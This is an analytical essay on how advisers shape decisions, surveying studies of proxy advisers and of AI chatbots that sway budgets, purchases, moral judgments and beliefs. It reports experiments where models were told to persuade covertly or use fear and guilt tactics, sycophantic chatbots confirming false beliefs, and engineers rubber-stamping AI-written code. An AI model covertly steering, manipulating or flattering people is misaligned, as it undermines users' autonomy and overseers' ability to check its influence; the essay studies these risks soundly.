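Politicians also resist information they dislike. In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted evidence that sometimes contradicted their attitudes. The politicians tended to misread such evidence, and giving them more of it increased the influence of their prior attitudes. An official who wants to change a councillor's mind may therefore do better with one clear figure than with a long report.

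Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) tested whether information changes what governments do, in two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued large studies more than small ones. In the second, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a session about reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap measure that had worked elsewhere. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

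That is a power of 0.1 by Dahl's measure, compared with no advice on the subject. The effect is considerable for one short session, and selection cannot explain it because the invitations were assigned at random. But the conditions were very favourable, since the letters cost little, hardly any voters object to them, and the researchers had nothing to gain.

American cities have been slower to act on evidence they helped produce. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a national nudge unit, mostly to test different wordings of letters and other messages. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones they adopted. Whether the city was already sending the message before the trial mattered most. Cities kept the new version of an existing message 67% of the time,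 but continued with a message introduced by the trial only 12% of the time.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos mainly blame organisational inertia. Once somebody has changed the wording of a water bill, the new wording goes out automatically every month, but a new letter needs someone to pay for it and remember to send it. A low rate of adoption shows that a principal can ask for advice, receive good evidence and still do nothing. Even so, the advice may have had an effect, since among cities that would never have thought of the new letter, adoption has gone from 0% to 12%.

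### How shareholders vote

Large investment funds own shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold their annual meetings within a few months of each other. Many funds therefore pay proxy advisers, firms that study the questions on the ballot and recommend how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. They can also submit votes for their clients, and some clients have their votes follow the recommendations automatically unless the client steps in.

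Shareholders usually vote as ISS recommends, but they might do so even if ISS had no influence. ISS asks investors for their views when it revises its guidelines, and a badly run company may lose votes whatever ISS recommends. In 2010 Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan tried to account for such differences between companies in director elections. They estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of the votes, much less than a simple comparison suggests.

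Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016) found a better comparison in an ISS rule about executive pay. ISS looked more closely at a company's pay plan if the company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the industry medians. Companies just below the cutoff are much like those just above it, but the closer look makes a negative recommendation more likely. A sudden drop in shareholder support at the cutoff is therefore good evidence of ISS's influence. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression-discontinuity design.

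Suppose that falling just below the line makes a negative recommendation 16 percentage points more likely and lowers average support for pay plans by 4 points. Only 16 companies in every 100 got a different recommendation because of the rule, so the whole drop must come from them. The effect of a negative recommendation is then

4 / 0.16 = 25 percentage points.

Malenko and Shen's actual estimate, for votes in 2010 and 2011, was also 25 points. It applies most directly to companies near the line, where the case for or against the pay plan may have been unusually close. Even so, it is strong evidence that selection alone does not explain why votes match recommendations.

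A 25-point drop seldom defeats a pay plan, because shareholders usually approve these plans with about 90% of the vote. The vote is also only advisory, so the board keeps the right to set pay. But the drop would leave support at about 65%, and when support is below 70%, ISS examines how the board responds and may then recommend against directors. David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found in 2015 that many companies changed their pay plans before the vote in ways proxy advisers were known to favour, and that share prices tended to fall in response. Vote counts don't show this influence, because a company that has already changed its plan gets a positive recommendation and wins easily.

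Investors differ in how much they rely on ISS. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry reported in 2015 that over a quarter of American mutual funds followed its recommendations almost entirely. Funds that had more to gain from doing their own research were more likely to vote independently. A fund that owns 0.01% of a company would gain too little from a week's research on the chief executive's bonus to justify the effort.

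### Proxy advisers lose ground to AI

Company executives and Republican politicians have long complained that proxy advisers have too much power, and in 2025 the complaints began to have more effect. Texas passed a law requiring proxy advisers to disclose when their advice rests on considerations other than shareholders' financial interests. A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis shortly before it was due to take effect. In October Glass Lewis announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing a standard set of recommendations and instead help clients vote according to their own policies. In December President Trump ordered the federal agencies overseeing securities, competition and pensions to review the industry.

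Some investors are replacing the advisers. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business, which looks after more than $7 trillion, would stop using proxy advisers for its votes at American companies. It would instead use an internal AI system called Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers.

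The portfolio managers still have an adviser, but their own employer controls it. This removes the conflict of interest that ISS has from selling services to the companies whose ballots it assesses, but JPMorgan also does business with many of those companies. If large investors build separate systems, a single recommendation may no longer move a quarter of the votes at a company, though systems that rely on similar models and data may still all make the same mistake. Outsiders will also find the influence harder to measure. Malenko and Shen could measure ISS's influence because ISS had published its rule and researchers could obtain its recommendations, but an investor need not publish what its own system recommended to its staff.

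### When advice moves decisions

Advice seems to have the largest effect when the principal has little at stake, little time and no other source of advice. A fund with a tiny holding, thousands of ballots and one subscription to ISS meets all three conditions. The Brazilian mayors had little to lose by sending a letter, and probably nobody else was telling them about the research. Johnson had much at stake, and he twice refused reprisals that Taylor and the Joint Chiefs wanted. These comparisons are loose, since a president and a pension fund differ in many other ways, but Iliev and Lowry found the same pattern among funds doing the same job.

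Low stakes alone don't lead governments and shareholders to follow advice if doing so takes work. Following ISS is easy because a fund can leave its voting system on the default, whereas an American city had to keep sending a new letter. Time pressure also strengthens advisers, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and can leave even a well-informed principal with something close to Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it choice.

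High stakes make a principal examine the listed options more carefully, but they do not add options to the list. President Johnson received plenty of competing advice about how to bomb North Vietnam but almost none about how to leave South Vietnam. A principal in that position may reject one recommendation after another and still choose among options that the same few people wrote.

A decision that matters little to the principal may matter a great deal to someone else. When a fund leaves a pay vote to its adviser, the outcome hardly affects the fund, but an executive may lose millions or a director may lose their seat.

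## What experiments with AI advisers show about choices and values

Researchers cannot go back to 1964 and give President Johnson a staff with different views, but they can run something close to that test with AI advisers. They can change an adviser's aim by editing a few lines of instructions, keep everything else the same, and randomly assign people to each version, so people's preference for like-minded advisers cannot explain the results. Most of these experiments use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some, researchers instruct the model to push people in a particular direction. In others, its only aim is to help, as in most everyday use, and the effects tend to be smaller.

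### Dividing a city's budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the minister's flood budget. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor and divide spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each person wrote down a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The researchers had secretly instructed some chatbots to take liberal positions and others to take conservative ones, and had left the rest neutral.

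People moved toward the chatbot's politics even when it disagreed with their own party.

| Average change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot. The differences from the neutral chatbot were statistically clear for education in both groups, for the Democrats' increase for veterans, and for the Republicans' cut to public safety. In Yaniv's experiments, people who had written down their own estimate tended to stay close to it. These mayors had done the same but still changed their allocations. Nearly half of them asked the chatbot for its opinion.

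The city was imaginary, and the mayors did not have to face voters. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. In a separate task about obscure political topics, even the chatbot with neutral instructions moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually support.

### Selling books, investments and supplements

A commercial adviser usually wants the client to buy a particular product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured.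 Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How participants chose | Took a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
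| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The two chatbots without labels or concealment differed only in whether they had instructions to persuade. By Dahl's measure, those instructions had a power of 0.612 − 0.268, or about 0.34, over whether someone took a sponsored book. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference by itself. Labels did not clearly reduce the effect, which fits the earlier evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest protects clients poorly. Hiding the intention to persuade made it harder to detect but reduced the chatbot's influence by about 20 percentage points.

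Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so most of the people who had wanted their book still wanted it. But the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, whereas a shop would promote the books that earned it the most. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and a reader without a firm favourite lost little by taking one.

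Google DeepMind ran a larger set of experiments with its Gemini 3 Pro model, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had a secret goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the experiments tested whether a biased conversation influences people more than biased written material does.

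It worked much better for investments, where it also made people more willing to stake a real bonus on their plan. They believed the money would be invested, but the researchers only pretended to invest it. On public policy, the conversations changed people's views and made them more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on whether they gave up part of their bonus for the cause. The effects were weakest for supplements, where the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less than the cards did, perhaps because the cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive.

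In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its responses when told to and in 9% when given only the goal. Yet in most comparisons the two versions were about equally effective. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to be persuaded. An auditor who checked only for manipulative tactics would therefore miss much of the influence, because a model can apparently produce most of it with ordinary one-sided arguments.

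### Changing moral judgments

People could choose a different book or fund just because they believe something new about it, so these experiments show little about what people want. Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence by measuring moral judgments before and after a conversation, and again two weeks later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. Average ratings that began at about 7.5 fell to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Those that began at 3.2 rose to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for scenarios people discussed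 with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot had small and inconsistent effects on how severely people would punish the acts.

This chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway when people rate again. The comparison scenarios are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out such drift. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their only evidence is that participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

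In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each of 124 people one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never using a person as a mere means, and the other from consequences. Participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

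In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm. In the other ten, a similar act does not. Someone who strictly follows a rule against harm rejects the act in all 20, while someone who looks only at consequences rejects it in the second ten. The researchers' method treats each person as judging by consequences with probability U and, when not doing so, rejecting harm on principle with probability D. The chance of rejecting a harmful act is then

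U + (1 − U)D when the act isn't worth it, and (1 − U)D when it is.

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. If someone rejects nine of the ten acts that aren't worth it and five of the ten that are, U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The two leanings can therefore change separately, as they did in this study. The rule-based chatbot raised D without clearly changing U, and the consequence-based chatbot raised U without clearly changing D.

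Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their rule-based leaning and 0.98 in their consequence-based leaning. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 puts the average person in one group above about 82% of people in the other. Much of the effect remained two weeks later, when the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. But people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, and may only have remembered a good argument about each one. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly addresses this problem by asking about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based leaning, and people with a stronger leaning of this kind were less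 willing to vote for any of the new policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect, as the researchers had predicted, because people who judge by consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be.

The evidence on policies is indirect because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not participants' moral leanings, and people with strong moral rules may dislike new policies for other reasons. The two studies do show that a few conversations can change how people answer moral questions for at least two weeks. Neither study tested whether the chatbot had educated or dominated people, for example by checking whether they could still argue the other side.

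### Chatbots without an aim

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one with no instructions to steer them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six widely used models, mostly about public policy. The models were not told to persuade. A comparison group talked to the same models about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average changes were modest compared with those in studies where researchers told a model to persuade.

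Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, which is some reassurance that the models were informing people. However, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations.

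All six models had similar effects, so switching from one to another would probably have made little difference to a voter. No single model therefore had much power, in Dahl's sense, compared with another. As with human advisers who share an outlook, their joint influence can be seen only by comparing them with a different kind of adviser, such as the citizens and experts in the polls.

A common worry about ordinary chatbots is sycophancy, the tendency to favour what the user already thinks or wants to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether it distorts choices. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger or how much to invest. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot that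 imitated ordinary consumer products.

The chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to flatter users and raised 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet across the 30 tasks, the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations after a chat. For example, if people who lean toward generosity would give a stranger $2 on average and the others would give $1, a smaller gap would mean a difference of less than $1. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected such advice to push people further apart.

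Conlon and Schwardmann argue that this happens because even a flattering chatbot mentions things people had not considered. In tasks with a right answer, people who talked to it did slightly better. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, but it was still no larger than without a chat. Sycophancy therefore affects choices, but in this experiment useful information usually outweighed it. This chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of the 54 other models the researchers tested.

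Personal quarrels may be different. Conlon and Schwardmann discuss an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked about a conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair it than those who talked to one that resisted them. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have been better off thinking alone, but it does show that the level of sycophancy matters when someone has a grievance and wants support for it.

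A chatbot that narrows the gap between people's choices also influences them. If people who would have given $2 and people who would have given $1 both move toward $1.50, the chatbot has changed nearly everyone's choice. When a task has no right answer, nobody can say whether they now choose better.

### Trusted advice that changed nothing

The most striking null result comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The study offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided alone. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as the human advisers.

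People rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, each by around 0.9 standard deviations. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. But the differences in how much people gave were not statistically significant. The average was £25.80 for those who talked to the AI, £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those without advice. A study of this size could easily miss a difference of less than about £6. The people with advisers had also stated a first preference before the conversation, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

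Maier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the advice. When they asked the model to make the decision outside any conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It had adapted to the people it was talking to, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

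Suppose someone plans to give £30 and moves 27% of the way toward any advice, like the average student in Yaniv's study. An adviser who recommended £97 would raise the gift to about £48, while one who recommended £37 would raise it to about £32, a change too small for this study to detect. People might well give less weight to advice as extreme as £97, but the contrast would remain. An adviser that keeps its advice close to what people already plan is one of Dahl's chameleons, and can still be very popular.

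A small experiment had similar results. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed with them or gave a balanced view. The share who changed their opinion was 59% with the disagreeing chatbot, 33% with the agreeing one and 31% with the balanced one. With so few people, only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

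### Why some AI advisers move people more

The adviser's aim seems to matter most. In the book experiment, the same models, with the same catalogue and layout, sold more than twice as many sponsored books when they were instructed to persuade. No other comparison isolates a single cause as cleanly. Maier's model was instructed to give advice and stay on the subject, while the steered models in the other studies were set up to move people toward a particular outcome.

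Chatbots can influence choices even when those choices have real consequences. Salvi's readers chose books that they could keep, and most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid out according to the choice. The influence may depend on whether following the advice costs people money. Choosing one book over another costs nothing, but donating leaves people with less for themselves. Chatbots changed moral ratings but not donations, and in the DeepMind experiments, too, the model changed views on policy without clearly increasing donations.

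The length of contact also differed. Lyu's participants each discussed 20 dilemmas with their chatbot, exchanging about 49 messages, while Maier's spent around four minutes on one decision. Longer contact could plausibly change people's values more, as two years of visits changed the minister's. But Salvi's readers changed their choices in a single session, and none of these studies varied only the length of contact. The longest follow-up was two weeks, so the studies don't show what a year of daily advice would do.

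### What people ask of Claude

Researchers need records of real conversations to see how people use AI advice outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

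Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common kind was the potential for false beliefs, as when Claude agreed with someone that their relatives and colleagues were secretly working together against them. Severe cases of this kind occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would mean 76,000 cases a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. In other conversations, people asked Claude whether they were in the wrong in a relationship and accepted its judgment that a partner was "toxic" or "manipulative". Some asked it to write their messages to a partner and sent them with few or no changes. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

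Potential for harm here means that somebody handed over a judgment or a decision, or heard a doubtful belief confirmed, even if their values and actions did not change. The researchers compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which creates a risk whether or not the doctor abuses it. A person who asks Claude to decide whether to leave an abusive partner may count the same whether the advice is wise or terrible.

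The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. In 0.018% of conversations, people seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a partner a message about which they later wrote "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief. The researchers found no case in which a person's moral judgment had clearly become inauthentic, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Someone whose values have changed may have no complaint, which was Lukes's point about power without a grievance, and most people who regret taking advice don't return to tell the chatbot.

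For that reason, Sharma and colleagues think these figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. But classification errors could also make the figures too high. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is good but doesn't rule out mistakes that rare. The study also doesn't compare AI users with people who asked a friend or nobody.

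In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than the rest. Ratings stayed high when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but were low when there were signs that they regretted an action. Users who rate conversations aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a company that trained its chatbot only to please users could encourage potentially harmful conversations. A model that Anthropic had trained to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless neither strongly favoured the risky answers nor reliably rejected them.

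Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Their tasks involved puzzles and small sums of money, whereas many of the flagged conversations were about lovers, families and illness. People may want information when they invest but support when they quarrel. In Maier's study, people who thought their adviser had agreed with them also found the adviser less manipulative, so sycophancy is unlikely to make people wary.

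### Advisers that are often wrong

A principal who notices bad advice can stop listening. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far people still followed it.

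When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliable AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The questions were hard to judge without feedback, since students in an earlier test had answered fewer than half of them correctly. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

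People rarely get this kind of feedback on the advice that matters most. A forecast about a once-in-a-century flood may take decades to check, and there is no established answer to whether a minister should care more about floods or taxes. The minister in Crawford and Sobel's model can correct for an adviser's bias because the minister already knows about it, but Jones's participants had to discover the bias and failed to do so without feedback.

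Telling people about the bias can reduce its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question they had answered in a way most economists reject. The chatbot persuaded people in both parties, but it had less influence on those who had read a warning that it was politically biased. Salvi's labels had no such clear effect, perhaps because readers have no particular reason to resent a novel's sponsor, whereas partisans have learned to distrust the other side. In Fisher's study, participants who noticed the bias were influenced just as much as those who didn't, but they weren't randomly assigned to notice it, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with warnings.

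People sometimes prefer an adviser who disagrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and then showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. People most often picked the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. They chose it 40% of the time, more often than the adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision. An adviser that disagrees in this way can show people something they have missed, but it is also well placed to mislead them, because it argues for an unwelcome conclusion from premises they already accept.

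The participants were more cautious about letting an AI act for them than about taking its advice. For new tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. Such caution protects a person's formal authority, but Fisher's mayors kept the final decision too, and their budgets still moved toward the chatbot's politics.

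## Who holds the power when AI advises governments and firms

Some heads of government now consult chatbots, as Fisher's imaginary mayors did. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). The remark set off a public debate in Sweden. In the same week OpenAI said it would make ChatGPT available across the US government (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*).

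In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a political dispute. Opposition politicians criticised him, and his office replied that he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) contrasts Lee with President Trump, who said in September that he uses AI but would not say how. Senator Tommy Tuberville has said he uses long drives to ask ChatGPT about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid.

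These statements show that leaders use chatbots, but not that chatbots change what they decide. Lee already had a position, so Gemini's answer may have done more to persuade the public than to persuade him. A journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or was just endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026) answered in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that there is no simple way to monitor this, and that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account. She added that a chatbot may not have drawn its answer from the sources it lists, though readers can still check whether those sources support it. Checking the sources would expose a false claim, but it would not reveal options the chatbot left out.

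### Official advisers

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its Cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each matter before the Cabinet and recommend what to do, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

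At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The government also plans to move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Where that happens, the AI will make decisions as well as advise on them.

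In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) used Romanian bills to test whether commercial models are good enough for such work. They gave six models descriptions of 15 changes to the law and asked each model, five times, to write the most likely official explanation. Another language model then scored how close each answer came to the real explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

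The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into Romanian law. For bills with unusual political origins, they invented plausible reasons. Claude Haiku tended to find the right kinds of argument but sometimes got dates wrong or made up article numbers. A legislator would have the most trouble spotting mistakes in the unusual bills, because there is no standard justification to compare the model's version with.

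The test also rewards a model for repeating the sponsors' case for a bill. A legislator voting on the bill needs to know what the sponsors left out, but a model could score 5 out of 5 without mentioning any of it.

Ordinary citizens also use chatbots mostly for practical political work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations, and people asked for information, drafts and summaries far more often than they argued. Such requests may not be harmless, because whoever summarises a bill chooses what to leave out.

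### Code that people review

Some firms have gone further than most governments. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. People direct this work and review the results.

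Claude may write most of the code without deciding what it should do, just as a secretary may type every word of a minister's letters without having any power over policy. The 26% figure is more relevant because leading research includes choosing what to try next, but it is the company's estimate of its own work. Neither figure measures how much of the review is real checking. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an engineer who approves code without learning what it does has formal authority, while Claude, or whoever controls Claude, has real authority.

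An approval rate can't settle this. An engineer who approves 95% of Claude's changes may have read them all and found 95% of them good, or may have read none. A firm could find out more by planting faults. Suppose reviewers with plenty of time catch 80% of planted faults, while reviewers on an ordinary working day catch 32%. If people either read a change properly or just sign it, the share they really check is

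0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40.

The other 60% is rubber-stamping. This may be sensible if those changes are trivial, so the firm should repeat the test separately for the changes that matter most. It should also plant some code that runs without errors but does something other than what the engineer asked for. Automatic tests can catch code that crashes, but the engineer may be the only one who would notice that a project has taken a direction nobody chose. If each engineer has ten times as much code to review in the same number of hours, each line gets a tenth of the time.

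### Does the AI have aims of its own?

Suppose the minister's AI system recommends a flood budget of 60 and she signs it, but she would have signed a budget of 40 if a differently built system had recommended that. The power over her might belong to the AI, the company that trained it, the official who wrote its instructions, or nobody. To decide among them, we can ask whose aims the advice served, who could have changed it, and who gained from it.

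An AI may lean in a particular direction even when nobody has told it to. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to play a minister or central banker and rate economic policies from 0 to 100. The forecast effects of each policy varied independently across 640 combinations, and the model rated each combination 100 times.

| Forecast effect of the policy | Average change in the rating |
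|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| More inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank trouble | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

These numbers reflect a particular judgment about trade-offs. A policy that lowers unemployment but raises both debt and inflation gains 15.9 points and loses 16.1, so its rating hardly changes. A minister who worries more about inflation than the rating does would reject that policy.

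Chupilkin calls the pattern left-leaning, but that description depends partly on how large the forecast changes were. The low-growth version still put growth half a point above the existing forecast, and the high-growth version put it two points above. A choice between growth and recession might have affected the ratings much more. The models are also old now, and they had to answer with a single number and were given almost no context. Lucau and Voicu think models' lack of knowledge about local politics is a greater danger for legislators than a stable ideology.

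An AI can consistently favour one option without aiming to bring it about. An official who wanted 60 and met resistance might raise the forecasts or quietly drop 40 from the list. An AI that did such things whenever a minister hesitated would be acting as if it had an aim, but an AI that gave flood damage a heavy weight and still costed 40 honestly when she asked would not. Chupilkin's experiment can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the models could act only once.

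The AI also gains nothing obvious from a bigger flood budget, since it has no salary or department. It could have advised otherwise if it had been given different instructions, but then somebody else was choosing. By Lazar's test, an AI under its developers' effective control doesn't hold the power. If the developers can't detect or correct what the AI is doing, they lack that control, and the AI becomes a more serious candidate for holding the power.

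### The company, the official or nobody

The company that trained the AI clearly has aims and could have trained it differently. What the company gains from the AI's advice depends on the subject. It has little reason to care whether a country spends 40 or 60 on floods, but it cares a great deal about AI laws, electricity for data centres and government software contracts. A minister who asks a chatbot how strictly to regulate AI has an adviser with a conflict of interest, much like a patient who asks a surgeon whether to have surgery. On floods, the company gains mainly if the minister keeps using the product, which may encourage it to build a chameleon.

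A company may not have intended its model to lean one way, or even know that it does. Lukes would still hold the company responsible if it could have found out, and any developer could afford to check using Chupilkin's method.

The official who writes an AI adviser's instructions is often more likely to hold the power than the AI itself. This person may want a larger department, could have written different instructions, and gains if the minister signs. In the UAE's system, recommendations draw on an approved set of inputs and sources, so whoever approves the set decides what the 32 advisers can take into account. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system also links new topics to earlier Cabinet decisions. Unless somebody corrects for it, this could favour proposals that resemble those already approved. The experiments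 on AI advice also support the view that instructions matter more than the model, since instructions to persuade made a large difference, while six ordinary models from different developers had similar effects.

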